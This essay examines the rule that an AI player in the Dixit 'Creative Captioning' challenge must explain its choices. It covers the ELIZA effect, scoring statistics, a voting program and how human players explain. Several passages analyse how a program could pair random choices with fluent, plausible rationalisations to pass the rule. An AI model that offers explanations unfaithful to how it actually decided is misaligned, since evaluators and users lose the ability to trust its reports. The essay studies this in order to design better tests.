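# Explanation requirements for game-playing AI: how to tell reasoned choices from random ones

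## Dixit, the Eliza effect and the rule that an AI player must explain itself

Dixit is a 2008 party game in which players match short phrases to dreamlike picture cards. One player secretly picks a card and says a few words for it, and the others try to find that card among several. The best phrases tend to be a little cryptic, so sometimes a player scores with an odd phrase and nobody else knows whether the player had a reason for it or whether it was just vague enough for other people to find their own reasons. This hardly matters among friends, who can ask. It matters more when the player is a computer program and people want to take its success as evidence that it understands pictures, language and other minds.

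*Creative Captioning* (Kunda and Rabkina, 2020) proposed Dixit as a test for AI and, to deal with the Eliza effect, required the program to be able to explain why it chose each card and each phrase. It is less clear what such an explanation can prove, because a player can give a good reason for a choice that it made for a bad reason, or for none.

### A round of Dixit

The box holds 84 cards with storybook-style illustrations, many of them surreal, such as a knightly rabbit in front of three doors or a person on a tall ladder chiselling a cloud into a pigeon. Each player holds six cards. In every round, one player is the storyteller, who secretly picks a card, lays it face down and gives a clue for it. The clue can be a word, a phrase, a line from a song, a film title or a noise. Every other player picks a card from their own hand that also fits the clue and adds it face down as a decoy.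 The storyteller shuffles these cards and turns them up. Everyone except the storyteller then votes in secret for the card they think is the storyteller's, and nobody may vote for their own.

If some but not all voters find the storyteller's card, the storyteller and each voter who found it get 3 points. If everybody or nobody finds it, the storyteller gets 0 and all the other players get 2 points each. A decoy also earns its owner 1 point for every vote it receives. For example, in a five-player game with Ana as storyteller, Ben and Chloe find her card, while Dev and Ema vote for Ben's decoy. Ana and Chloe get 3 points each, Ben gets 5, and Dev and Ema get nothing. The role of storyteller then passes clockwise, until somebody reaches 30 points or the deck runs out.

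A clue that plainly describes the card scores nothing, because everybody finds the card, and a clue with no connection to it usually scores nothing either. Kunda and Rabkina give examples that fall in between. For the rabbit, they offer "A difficult choice among three options" and "Monty Hall". The second is clever because it works only for people who know the probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three closed doors, so it should split most tables. They also offer "Scary", for which they see two candidate cards. That clue might split a table just as well without being clever, and it would then earn the same points, so the score can't be used to tell why the storyteller chose a clue.

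### The ten conditions

They call the wider problem creative captioning, which means producing and understanding captions that are clever, interesting or abstract, whereas ordinary image captioning aims at literal description. They expected Dixit to keep researchers busy for one to two decades and set ten conditions for a match between a program and people.

Several of these conditions only set the scope. The program must play both roles, against three to five humans, in an agreed language and cultural setting. Others prevent players from winning in ways that have little to do with the skill being tested. The cards must be new to everyone, for example from an expansion pack, so that the program cannot use clues prepared in advance. The human players must be strangers to one another, so that they cannot rely on inside jokes. Clues must be short and consist only of text; Kunda and Rabkina suggest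 a limit of four words. The players connect online and exchange only cards, clues and votes.

The human players also do not know which player is the machine, and they may not know that a machine is playing. If they knew, they would guess how a program plays and vote on those guesses, which would change the game.

The tenth condition is that the program "must be able to explain all of its actions". Kunda and Rabkina include it partly to prevent a win through the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output reads as if it understood. Their other reason is that human players commonly explain their choices anyway, which "serves to show that choices were not made completely at random". They consider the rule reasonable for the human players too.

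Showing that a choice was not completely random is much easier than ruling out the Eliza effect. A program that always names the largest object in the picture, or always goes by the dominant colour, is not choosing at random, but most people wouldn't say it had an idea about the card. To rule out the Eliza effect, the explanation has to distinguish a program that understood from one that only seemed to, even though the explanation is itself more text from the program that wrote the clue.

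### ELIZA

The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a person typing sentences at a typewriter connected to a computer, which types back. The program followed a script, a set of rules that the user could replace, and the well-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases the patient's statements as questions.

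The program scanned each sentence for keywords; the largest dictionary at the time had about fifty. Some keywords outranked others, and each came with templates for splitting a sentence into pieces and building a reply from them. In the published sample conversation, the user types "You don't argue with me." The program swaps the pronouns, which gives "I don't argue with you", and finds a template that fits: any words, then "I", then any words, then "you". The matching reply rule inserts the third piece, "don't argue with", into a fixed sentence to produce "WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU". None of these steps depends on the meaning of "argue". When the program found no keyword, it printed something like "PLEASE GO ON" or went back to a phrase from earlier in the conversation.

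The famous ELIZA transcript apparently had very little help. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running the original program on a restored version of its 1960s operating system, where it reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum argues that such output felt like understanding mostly because of what the person at the typewriter read into it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In this way, the human supplies the knowledge, insight and reasoning in the conversation. Weizenbaum adds that a reply which is hard to interpret may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a more elaborate explanation to make sense of it. Eventually the explanations become too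 strained, and the speaker's image of the partner collapses.

The Eliza effect applies uncomfortably well to Dixit. The game rewards clues that are hard to interpret, and voters have to find a meaning in them, so they are likely to find one even in a clue that a program chose at random.

It is harder to say how strong the effect is. The best-known story is about Weizenbaum's secretary. In his version, quoted in a short Open University history of AI, she had watched him work on the program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The project page *Weizenbaum's Secretary* records an attempt to identify her, which has not yet found a name. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, credits Douglas Hofstadter with naming the effect and warns that the information about ELIZA's impact on its users is anecdotal. Pruijt finds another popular story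 fairly hard to believe, in which someone using the program thinks they are chatting with a real person and grows furious at the answers.

Kunda and Rabkina cite a four-page article for the Eliza effect, "Eliza as a Therapeutic Tool" by J. W. O'Dell and J. Dickson, published in the *Journal of Clinical Psychology* in 1984. As its title indicates, the article is about using ELIZA in therapy, which is quite different from playing a competitive game with pictures.

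A later study in the same clinical setting is some evidence against the idea that people are easily fooled. Cristea, Sucala and David (2014), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, asked 138 professionals to rate two sessions, one with a trained human therapist and one with an Eliza program. Most judged the human better on every dimension. Practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy rated the two further apart than their colleagues did on matters such as the correct approach to the problem, though not on qualities such as empathy. But these raters were professionals with two whole sessions to compare, while a Dixit voter has only four words to go on.

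*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines communicate, and never meant to build an artificial therapist. This fits his own discussion, where he suggests experiments in which people believe that a human in another room is typing the replies, while the experimenter makes the program worse in controlled steps until they stop believing it. The Dixit challenge, with its hidden machine, closely resembles that design.

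Weizenbaum also thought explanation could dispel the illusion. Once a program's inner workings are explained in plain enough language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer sees a collection of procedures. This is weaker support for the tenth condition than it first appears, because Weizenbaum had written the rules himself and could point to the one that produced each reply. In the Dixit challenge the explanation comes from the player, and people read too much into a player's output. ELIZA could keep up a conversation about reasons without having any. Its therapist script answered the word "because" with lines such as "IS THAT THE REAL REASON" and "WHAT OTHER REASONS MIGHT THERE BE".

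Weizenbaum's own test of understanding was whether the subject could draw valid conclusions from what somebody told it, not whether it could keep talking.

### What the rule leaves open

The tenth condition is two sentences long and leaves several things for a match organiser to decide.

One issue is when the player should explain. Explaining before the vote gives away the card, since "three closed doors, like the puzzle" points straight at the rabbit, and a reason for a decoy exposes the decoy. After the vote, the player knows who chose what and can shape the reason to suit the result. An organiser might have every player write down a reason when playing the card and keep it sealed until the votes are in. That would stop players from fitting reasons to the votes, but a program could still pick a clue first and compose a reason for it a moment later.

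The organiser also has to decide who receives the explanation. If players may exchange only cards, clues and votes, an explanation either goes to a referee outside the game or breaks the rule. Kunda and Rabkina allow players to learn from one another's behaviour during the game, but players who read each other's written reasons after each round could learn much more than they would from votes.

The hidden identity makes this worse, because a machine that is the only player explaining its choices is no longer hidden. If everyone explains their choices, as the remark about human players seems to suggest, the machine stays hidden only while its explanations read like a person's.

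Would a true explanation read like a person's? Not necessarily. Kunda and Rabkina write the storyteller's task as a piece of optimisation. With *n* players, of whom *n* − 1 vote, let *V* be the number of votes for the storyteller's card. The program should pick the card and clue that maximise

P(0 < *V* < *n* − 1 | card, clue),

the probability that some voters find the card and some do not. A variant aims for the smallest expected number of votes above zero, because every voter who finds the card also collects 3 points. Now imagine a program that does exactly this and says "Monty Hall". The accurate reason is that, of all the clues it considered, this one had the best estimated chance of splitting the table. The estimate may well rest on doors and prizes, and Kunda and Rabkina think that a good one needs vision, language, a sense of story and some social reasoning. It may also rest on a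 crude regularity, such as that people's names tend to split tables. The condition does not fix which level an explanation has to reach. A program that wants to pass for human has every incentive to talk about doors.

The other players would be poor judges of the AI's explanations because they are competing for points. An outside panel could judge the explanations instead, but it would need a standard, since "able to explain" might mean anything from a relevant sentence to a full account of how the AI made its choice. There is also no penalty for a bad explanation.

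Some of this may have seemed less pressing in 2020. Kunda and Rabkina expected the language models of the day to struggle with creative captioning, and a program that could connect "Monty Hall" to a picture of a rabbit in one coherent sentence would have been remarkable. Today's models can write such a sentence for almost any card and phrase, including pairs matched at random.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

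In a 2020 paper on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing systems, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the choice, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the choice. A rationalisation is an explanation composed to fit a choice made in some other way, and it can be completely plausible.

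Suppose two programs each play the rabbit card with the clue "Monty Hall", and each gives the reason "three closed doors, as in the puzzle". The first identified the doors on the card, searched for well-known things that involve three doors, and rejected the clue "a difficult choice" as too easy. The second drew a name at random from a list of television hosts, and looked for a connection to the card only when it had to supply a reason. Both score the same points, and even an expert judge could not tell from the explanation alone that it is faithful for the first program and a rationalisation for the second. A third program might report that its clue had a 61 per cent chance of being guessed by some players but not all, the best of forty candidates. That explanation could be faithful, but most people would find it disappointing.

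Plausible explanations still have some value. Even the program with the list of hosts had to recognise what was on an unfamiliar card and know something about the puzzle to come up with the three doors. This is close to what a voter does in Dixit, and Kunda and Rabkina count understanding a caption as half of creative captioning. A program built like ELIZA would fail here, because stock phrases do not produce a specific link to a picture nobody has seen before. So an explanation requirement that a panel judges by plausibility excludes the crudest programs and tests a real ability, that of finding a connection between a card and a clue once both are known.

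But both reasons behind the tenth condition concern how the program arrived at its clue. One is to show that the clue was not random, and the other is to show that the program won by understanding the card and not through luck and a generous audience. Only a faithful explanation bears on either claim. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judges cannot establish faithfulness by reading and rating explanations, because judges who don't know how the system reached its answer can rate only how convincing the explanation sounds, and judges who already knew would not need it. Testing faithfulness therefore takes more than reading the explanation. For instance, someone could paint over the doors on the card and check whether the program still produces "Monty Hall".

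## What scores can and cannot show about random play

A player's score might show whether it was choosing at random, without anyone asking for its reasons. This works well for chess, where a program that picks legal moves at random will lose to almost anybody. It works much less well for Dixit storytellers, because a clue succeeds if some but not all of the other players find the storyteller's card, and that will usually happen even when they are all guessing.

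### How often an empty clue scores

Suppose a storyteller plays a card and says a word unrelated to any card on the table. The voters can only guess. With *n* players, there are *n* cards face up and *n* − 1 voters. Each voter can't vote for their own card, so they find the storyteller's with probability 1/(*n* − 1).

If the voters guess independently, they all miss with probability ((*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1), and they all hit with probability (1/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1). The clue scores in every other case, so

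P(score) = 1 − ((*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1) − (1/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1).

With five players, this is 1 − 81/256 − 1/256, or about 68%. With four or six players, it is about 67%.

If voters guessed blindly, an empty clue would earn the storyteller 3 points two times out of three. In practice, unrelated clues tend to fail because the other players choose their decoys after hearing the clue, so voters rarely have to guess blindly. In *Can They Dixit?*, Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) had AI models play whole games against one another. They point out that if a caption is random and another player holds a card that matches it better, most voters will choose that card and the storyteller will score nothing.

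To allow for this, let *p* be the chance that any one voter picks the storyteller's card, whatever the reason. Then

P(score) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) − *p*^(*n* − 1).

Suppose good decoys push *p* down to 0.05, which is a made-up figure, though not a wild one for a clue that happens to fit somebody else's card. Four voters then all miss 81% of the time, and the clue scores about 19% of the time. Here are the results for a few values of *p*:

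| Chance that each voter picks the storyteller's card | 4 players | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a decoy fits the clue much better) | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| Blind guess (33%, 25% or 20%) | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| 45% | 74% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% (the clue nearly describes the card) | 27% | 34% | 41% |

Where an empty clue falls between 19% and 68% depends on its wording. "A walk by the sea" will probably suit a card in another player's hand, even if the storyteller chose the clue at random, so a decoy may fit it better than the storyteller's card does. "Tuesday" suits nobody's cards, so the decoys fit no better than the storyteller's card and the voters have to guess. A storyteller who wants to play without looking at the cards therefore does best with clues that mean as little as possible. Knowing that the storyteller was doing this would hardly help the voters, since the clue contains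 no information about the card.

The formula also gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. At a five-player table, a storyteller scores 68% of the time whether each voter has a 75% chance of solving the clue or a 25% chance from guessing at random. A storyteller with that scoring rate may be giving clues that carry no information, or thoughtful clues that are slightly too easy.

### How many rounds it would take

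Human voters do better than random guessing. Hendrix and Spronck, in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Card Games*, collected 55,101 rounds from the online games site Boiteajeux and found that players picked the storyteller's card 45.0% of the time on average with five cards on the table. If each of four voters independently has that chance of picking the card, the storyteller scores about 87% of the time. Under these assumptions, a storyteller can hardly do better, since the maximum is 87.5%, reached when each voter's chance is 50%.

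It takes about 30 storyteller rounds to tell the human-like scoring rate of 87% from the 68% expected for empty clues when the other players guess at random. Suppose a storyteller passes if at least 25 of 30 clues score. A storyteller giving empty clues to random guessers would pass about 5% of the time, and one with the human-like rate would pass about 80% of the time. The resulting error rates, about 5% and 20%, are common in experiments. With many fewer rounds, the test would either pass more storytellers who give empty clues or fail more good ones.

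In a five-player game, each player is storyteller only two or three times. The players start with 30 of the 84 cards in their hands and draw five more in total after each round, so the deck runs out after about eleven rounds, if nobody reaches 30 points first. One player would need around fourteen games to be storyteller 30 times. Kunda and Rabkina want cards that none of the players has seen before, so an organiser would need around fourteen new decks.

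If the decoys keep the success rate of empty clues down to 19%, five rounds are enough for the test. A storyteller with an 87% success rate gets four or more rounds right about 87% of the time, while one with a 19% rate does so less than 1% of the time. But an organiser can't know in advance which comparison applies, because it depends on what the other players are holding and how empty the clue is.

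The 87% figure is also optimistic. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 four-player rounds from the same site, and the human clues scored in 60.0% of them. In Hendrix and Spronck's data, the average voter at a four-card table found the storyteller's card 53.1% of the time, and the formula predicts a scoring rate of 75% from that figure. An empty clue, with voters guessing blindly, would score 67% of the time. The margin of error for 200 rounds is about seven points either way, so the sample is too small to conclude that human clues do worse than an empty one, but it doesn't show that they do better either.

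The shortfall probably has to do with differences in clue difficulty. Suppose half of a storyteller's clues are easy and half are hard, and each voter solves the easy ones 75% of the time and the hard ones 31% of the time. The average is still 53%, but the clues score in only about 60% of rounds, because often all the voters solve an easy clue or none of them solve a hard one.

A storyteller can also score more often than the formula predicts, because the formula treats the voters as interchangeable. If Ben is certain to recognise "Monty Hall" and Chloe is certain to be misled by it, the clue is sure to score. Friends often do this, but it is harder among strangers, and Kunda and Rabkina require the players to be strangers.

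A single round shows very little about a clue. Kommers and colleagues showed the same 200 human clues, with the same cards, to a panel of four vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and write text. The panel's votes would have given points to 60.5% of the clues, almost exactly the human rate. But the panel and the original human voters agreed on which clues scored only about as often as expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between models and people, but most of it would occur without them. In a simulation where each clue was as easy for one audience as for the other, the two audiences still agreed only about 61% of the time, while two unrelated audiences with these scoring rates would agree about 52% of the time.

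This also means a storyteller can score well without precise clues. *DIXITWORLD*, an evaluation in which vision-language models play Dixit with one another, found that smaller models often excelled as storytellers with imaginative clues that did less to single out the card. Kommers and colleagues stopped relying on the game's own score as their main measure partly because completely ambiguous clues kept getting hits by chance.

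### Votes are better evidence

Voting has a much firmer baseline. The storyteller shuffles the cards, so a player who votes at random finds the right one with probability 1/(*n* − 1), regardless of how well the decoys fit or what the other players do. This is 33% with four cards, 25% with five and 20% with six. In Hendrix and Spronck's data, people averaged 53.1%, 45.0% and 40.2%, about 20 percentage points above chance at every table size.

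Votes also accumulate faster, because a player votes in every round except those in which it is the storyteller. It takes about 30 votes to tell 45% from 25% with roughly the error rates used above for storytellers. A player casts nearly nine votes in a five-player game, so three or four games would be enough.

A low score is weaker evidence for random voting than a high score is against it. Human players' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points at five-card tables, so a player one standard deviation below the average found the card only 27% of the time. Presumably most of these people were looking at the pictures and trying. Decoys have no fixed baseline, because the number of votes a decoy draws depends on how well the other cards fit the clue.

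An organiser can test whether a program votes at random without asking for any explanation. Passing that test does not show whether the program has understood the cards.

### A good voter that never saw the cards

Hendrix and Spronck built a program that voted almost as well as people did without using the card images. It used records of earlier games, in which each card was just a number from 1 to 84, and lists of words that a person had written after looking at the cards. It also used Google, because many clues are references that a search can identify. For instance, "Cue the sun" is a line from the film *The Truman Show*, and a player who says it may well mean the same card as a player who names the film.

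Given a clue and the cards on the table, the original version went through these steps:

1. It looked for the same clue in the earlier games. If that clue had ever referred to one of the cards on the table, the program picked the card it had referred to most often.
2. Otherwise it searched for the clue on Google and took the address of the first page from Wikipedia or the book site Goodreads. If earlier clues had led to the same address, it picked the card on the table that they had most often referred to.
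3. If the address was new, it compared the words on the page with a list of words for each card and picked the closest match. The lists came from earlier clues, from players' explanations and from the handwritten descriptions, and a word counted for more if it was common for that card and rare for the others.
4. If the search found no suitable page, it compared the words of the clue itself with the lists.

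The best of six versions dropped the third step, because the text of the web pages did more harm than good, and kept the addresses of the top three search results instead of one. Hendrix and Spronck tested it on 5,510 clues. It found an identical earlier clue for 894 of them and voted correctly on 68.7% of those. Another 882 clues led to a familiar web address, and it got 66.2% of those right. For the remaining 3,734, it had only the words of the clue and got 33.8% right.

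Across all table sizes, the program found the right card 44.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for human players. If anything, this comparison understates the program's skill, because people could rule out their own card and the program didn't have one. Given the mix of table sizes in the data, random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time for the program and 27% for a person.

The program struggled when a clue didn't name anything visible on the card. For example, players had used "always look on the bright side of life" for a variety of cards, often to describe the whole situation rather than a particular object.

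Spronck's *Research* page lists the earlier work as a white paper. *An Internet-assisted Dixit-playing AI* (Vatsakis, Mavromoustakos Blom and Spronck, 2022) developed the approach further. According to Kommers and colleagues, the 2022 system also concentrated on voting, and it combined human data, language processing and internet search. It had more than twice as much data as the earlier work, with 116,226 rounds played by people between July 2012 and September 2021. The team cleaned the records by hand, removing clues that were only a web address and most clues that weren't in English, but keeping well-known expressions such as "carpe diem". They also released the data publicly.

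More data should help because it raises the chance that somebody has given the same clue before. Hendrix and Spronck suggested adding clues for this reason and said that it "effectively brute-forces the problem". Such a program could become an excellent voter while relying entirely on people's earlier descriptions of the cards.

Thousands of people had looked at the cards and said what came to mind, and the program made sensible use of what they said, so I think it would be unfair to call this cheating.

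A faithful explanation of the program's vote would be that people who gave this clue before usually meant card 40. That explanation proves that the vote wasn't random, but it also shows that the program would have voted the same way if somebody had swapped the artwork on cards 12 and 40.

Kunda and Rabkina's challenge excludes this program through the rule about unseen cards. With a new deck, the records of earlier games are useless and someone would have to write new word lists. The explanation requirement would exclude the program only if the judges decided that "people usually mean this one" is the wrong kind of reason.

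### Rules without thought, and thought with some chance in it

A much simpler player that is also not random always votes for the first card in the row, or for the second if the first is its own. Its explanation is short, true and easy to check. Because the storyteller shuffles the cards, this player finds the right one exactly as often as a random voter does, 25% of the time at a five-player table.

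The standard that Kunda and Rabkina mention, a choice that is not completely random, is therefore too low to be of much use. It could also rule out well-reasoned choices. A storyteller might think of five good clues for a card and roll a die to pick one. The final choice is random, but the storyteller has already done all the work that matters. Language models normally operate a bit like this, since they pick each next word at random, with some words more likely than others. Kommers and colleagues generated their models' clues this way, which doesn't show whether the models had taken in the picture. An organiser wants to rule out choices that don't depend on the card and the clue in any relevant way, whether they are random or follow an irrelevant rule.

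### A random chooser with a fluent explainer

Suppose the program with the list of television hosts also picks its cards at random, and is split into two parts. The chooser draws a card and a clue, and the explainer receives both and writes the most convincing reason it can find. The judges see the two parts as one player. If the rule only requires a player to give an acceptable reason for every choice, the two parts satisfy it whenever the explainer is good enough, even though nothing in the explanation influenced the choice.

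The explainer has no information about how the chooser works. Somebody could replace the chooser with a person who agonises over every clue, and for the same card and the same clue the explainer would produce the same kind of text. In symbols,

P(text | card, clue, reasoned choice) = P(text | card, clue, random choice).

For a judge who has already considered the card and the clue, the text of an explanation is no evidence of how the player chose them. It may reveal a connection the judge missed, but that connection existed whether or not the player noticed it before choosing.

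A low score can expose this random player, but the explanation then contributes nothing. Kunda and Rabkina want a program that wins as well as explains itself, and a random player that Balepur and colleagues built averaged only 8.85 points in games played to 30. Scores are less able to expose a player that chooses less crudely. On familiar cards, a player could vote with Hendrix and Spronck's method, draw its clues from a list and have the explainer justify its choices. It would vote about as well as a person and give a good reason for every choice.

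The explainer really can link a picture with a phrase, so one could build a decent storyteller by running it *before* the choice, on many possible clues, and keeping a clue with a good link that isn't too obvious. The reason would then have played a part in the choice, even if its wording were exactly the same.

### What an accepted explanation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Here the claim is that the player reasoned its way to its choice, the alternative is that it chose at random and had an explainer produce the explanation, and the evidence is that a panel accepted the explanation.

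In a hypothetical example, a panel accepts 90% of the explanations that reasoning players give and 80% of those that random players give. The likelihood ratio for an accepted explanation is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so a judge who initially put the chance that the player was reasoning at 50% should raise it to only 53%. If the panel accepted only 20% of the random players' explanations, the ratio would be 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the judge should raise the chance to 82%.

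Reasoning players do equally well in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how often the panel accepts explanations for choices made without a reason. An organiser who checks only that good players can pass won't learn how often this happens.

With the lenient panel, a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance. The panel rejects reasoning players 10% of the time and random ones 20% of the time, so a rejection halves the odds that a player is reasoning, while an acceptance raises them by only an eighth. A weak explanation requirement can still help catch players that can't explain their choices at all.

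When each explanation is weak evidence, a judge needs more of them. Starting from even odds, a judge needs 25 accepted explanations in a row to become 95% confident that a player reasons if each one multiplies the odds by 1.125, but only two if each multiplies them by 4.5. This assumes that the explanations are independent tests, which is doubtful when the same explainer writes all of them.

Suppose the 80% arises because four out of five random players have an explainer that always convinces the panel, and the fifth has one that never does. Reasoning players still convince it 90% of the time, independently in each round. After one accepted explanation the ratio is 1.125, as before. After three it is 0.9³/0.8, or about 0.91, so three accepted explanations in a row are slight evidence that the player is random. People sometimes play a card for a poor reason, or for one they can't put into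 words, so a player that always has an excellent reason is a little suspicious.

An organiser could measure the acceptance rate for random players directly by drawing clues from a list, having a language model justify them, and mixing those justifications with real explanations before the panel reads them. Measuring the rate for reasoning players requires explanations from people who chose their own clues. The Boiteajeux records contain many of these, since storytellers left an explanation in 26% of rounds.

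## How human players explain their cards and clues

Dixit players do explain their choices, but when explaining is optional, they do so much less often than the tenth condition would require. Kunda and Rabkina say that explaining is common among human players, citing one work about a classroom exercise and another about a game for art exhibitions. By their description, neither work includes a count of how often players explain a choice without being asked. The Boiteajeux records give a better idea, since storytellers there explained themselves in about one round in four.

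Piccolo and Guerra described the classroom exercise in 2010. In it, 19 graduate computing students in Brazil played Dixit with clues taken only from software design, such as design patterns, which are standard solutions to common programming problems. In the example that Kunda and Rabkina quote, a player holds the card with the rabbit and the three doors and says "Strategy", the name of a pattern that lets a program choose between versions of an algorithm. Another player could add a card with several water drops, because the pattern gathers several pieces of code under one abstraction.

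Both are good reasons, and the first starts from the same three doors as "Monty Hall". But the passage illustrates how to play and does not record what any of the 19 students said. The player in it thinks of the reason without saying it, and the only word spoken aloud is "Strategy". Most of the students liked the game and felt it helped them learn. They probably talked about why a card fits a pattern, since they were there to learn that, but this does not show that Dixit players usually explain themselves.

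Kunda and Rabkina also list a 2018 study by Vitancol and Baria that is closer to ordinary play. It followed visitors to a board game café and found that they communicated more as the game went on. That communication could include explanations, but it could equally be jokes and complaints. The Dixit challenge bans table chatter, which is where people most naturally give their reasons.

### One round in four

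The Boiteajeux site gives storytellers a place to explain their clue. Hendrix and Spronck list the explanation as one column of their early data and note that it is "seldom provided", without giving a number. The 26% figure, about 30,000 explanations, comes from Kommers and colleagues' count in the later, larger release. The two descriptions need not conflict, because some people would call 26% seldom, and the later data had been cleaned by hand. The cleaning also deleted web links from the explanations, so a storyteller who gave only a link to a song may count as having given no explanation.

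Even the 26% figure overstates how often players explained their choices. A five-player round contains ten choices: the storyteller's card and clue, four decoys and four votes. The record has room for only one explanation, from the storyteller. If every explanation covered both the card and the clue, players would have explained only about 5% of their choices. The other players had nowhere to record a reason, so this doesn't show that they would have refused to give one.

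An organiser who applied the tenth condition to these storytellers would fail them in about three rounds out of four, but nobody would conclude that they had picked those clues at random. Presumably some thought the clue was obvious once everyone had seen the card, while others wanted to start the next round or saw no point in typing a reason for strangers. A storyteller who had no reason for a clue would also leave the explanation blank.

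It is also unclear which players explain their clues. The columns that Hendrix and Spronck list identify the game, the round, the cards and the votes, but not the storyteller. So the 26% could come from everyone explaining about a quarter of their clues, or from a quarter of the players explaining all of theirs and the rest explaining none. Following one player through a game would not settle this either, because games in the early version last only about two rounds.

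The storytellers wrote their explanations after the round, when they knew how everyone had voted. They may well explain more often when a clue confused all the other players, or when the others missed a reference they were proud of. Researchers could check this easily, because the public data include the votes and the explanation for each round. The check would be worth doing before using these explanations to measure how often a panel accepts reasons from people who chose their own clues, because if storytellers mostly explain their obscure clues, the panel would be judging an unusual sample.

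### What a reason for a clue contains

Hendrix and Spronck sort clues by how many steps separate them from the picture. A direct clue, which they call one-layer, refers to something on the card. A two-step clue refers to something that refers to the card. They illustrate both with a card that includes a man in a top hat, a stairway, a cloud and a reflection in water.

| Kind of clue | Example | How it leads to the card |
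|---|---|---|
| Direct: describes what is happening | "follow me, gentleman" | The scene itself |
| Direct: names a person or work that the picture resembles | "Magritte" | The scene looks like a surrealist painting |
| Direct: hides a visible thing in a phrase | "is your file in the cloud?" | The cloud |
| Direct: gives a visible thing another name | "vampire" | The man in the top hat |
| Two-step: goes through a film, song or other work | "Cheek to Cheek" | A song from the film *Top Hat*, and so the hat |
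| Two-step: goes through a feature of another name | "Transylvania" | Where vampires come from, and so the man |

They add that players could in theory use longer chains but don't in practice. They don't report how many clues fall into each class.

An explanation of a direct clue mostly repeats what the other players can see. "There is a cloud" adds little once the storyteller has revealed a card with a cloud on it. An explanation of a two-step clue gives the intermediate step that connects the card to the clue, so somebody who has never heard of *Top Hat* learns something from it. This kind of explanation is also easy to check, in this case by finding out whether the song is in the film.

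Some clues are based on a mood or a whole situation, and neither class fits them well. Examples are "scary" and, for a picture of somebody in trouble, "always look on the bright side of life". The player can't point to one detail as the reason, and saying that the card is scary will not persuade another player who finds it cheerful.

Kommers and colleagues found it hard to sort clues into types. In an early version of their scheme, they gave each clue one label, depending on whether it worked through a visible feature, a concept, figurative language or a reference to something specific. They dropped this approach because many clues worked in several of these ways. For instance, "David and Goliath", for a card with two figures of different sizes, is both a biblical allusion and a fair description of the sizes.

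Some clues seemed simpler than they were. "Colors of the wind..." refers to a song from the film *Pocahontas*, and the card shows a woman who supposedly looks like the heroine, but the clue could pass for a vague description of the weather on the card. One of the people rating the clues looked up possible references with Google search and Gemini, Google's AI model, so that the raters would not have to know every song. An outsider with a search engine can thus often work out the link between a card and a clue without asking the storyteller.

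The classes leave out the other players, even though Hendrix and Spronck think that success in Dixit depends on judging the limits of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share. "Cheek to Cheek" is a good clue only if some voters know the film and others don't. "It's from *Top Hat*" explains why the clue fits the card, but not why the storyteller expected only some voters to recognize it, or why they preferred it to "vampire". A fuller reason would be something like "I thought one or two of you would know old musicals."

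### Games with a turn for explaining

In the exhibition game, explaining is part of the rules. *Investigating the Artist's Role in Social Group Games* (Vayanou, Sidiropoulou and colleagues, 2019) describes this relative of Dixit, which uses the paintings in a gallery in place of cards. The storyteller secretly picks a painting and tells a story about it, which can be anything from a few words to a whole anecdote. The voters then walk around looking for the painting, with no decoys. The vote is followed by a phase called Explanations, which the researchers describe as the main social phase of the game. The voters take turns revealing which painting they chose and why, and the storyteller reveals the right one last to keep up the suspense. The group then works out the scores.

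In May 2019, five visitors played this game at the Benaki Museum in Athens, among 14 paintings that Stefanos Rokos had based on songs by Nick Cave & The Bad Seeds. One player told a story about a rainy Easter on the island of Kefalonia, with octopuses on a grill, and explained that he had seen an octopus's tentacles in the painting. They were not tentacles, but Rokos loved the idea and corrected him only because somebody asked. Judges who marked explanations by their accuracy about the picture would have marked this one down, even though it was quite possibly the player's real reason for choosing the painting.

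Rokos joined in for a second round and told a very short story, "Twenty bitter juices". One of his paintings contains 20 buckets full of tears, as in the lyrics of the song, and he thought the answer was extremely evident, but not everybody found it. His reason described the picture accurately, but he had misjudged the other players. As in Dixit, the storyteller scores nothing if everybody solves the story, so if at least one of them found the painting, Rokos scored because it was harder to find than he expected.

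Unplanned events gave the best evidence that people enjoy explaining. Between the two rounds, the players met Rokos in the museum's coffee shop, and one suggested telling him the earlier stories to see whether he could find the paintings. Each player then revealed their painting and told him why they had picked it. In the second round, the group waited about five minutes for Rokos, who was talking to another visitor, although the organiser had suggested starting the explanations without him.

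The player whose story nobody had solved was reluctant to repeat it, because he feared it might offend the artist. By his turn, he had seen that Rokos was friendly, but he said he would probably have felt uncomfortable going first. People adapt their explanations partly to who is listening, and a nervous player might well have given a more flattering reason than the real one.

In *The ΠΙΣΕΤΟ Project*, an overview of the same work, Vayanou, Loumos and colleagues (2019) suggest that players' stories and explanations may reveal part of how visitors make sense of an exhibition, and that curators could use them as feedback. They believe this but did not test it. If several visitors see tentacles in a painting, that may be useful for a curator to know even if some of them noticed the tentacles only while explaining their vote.

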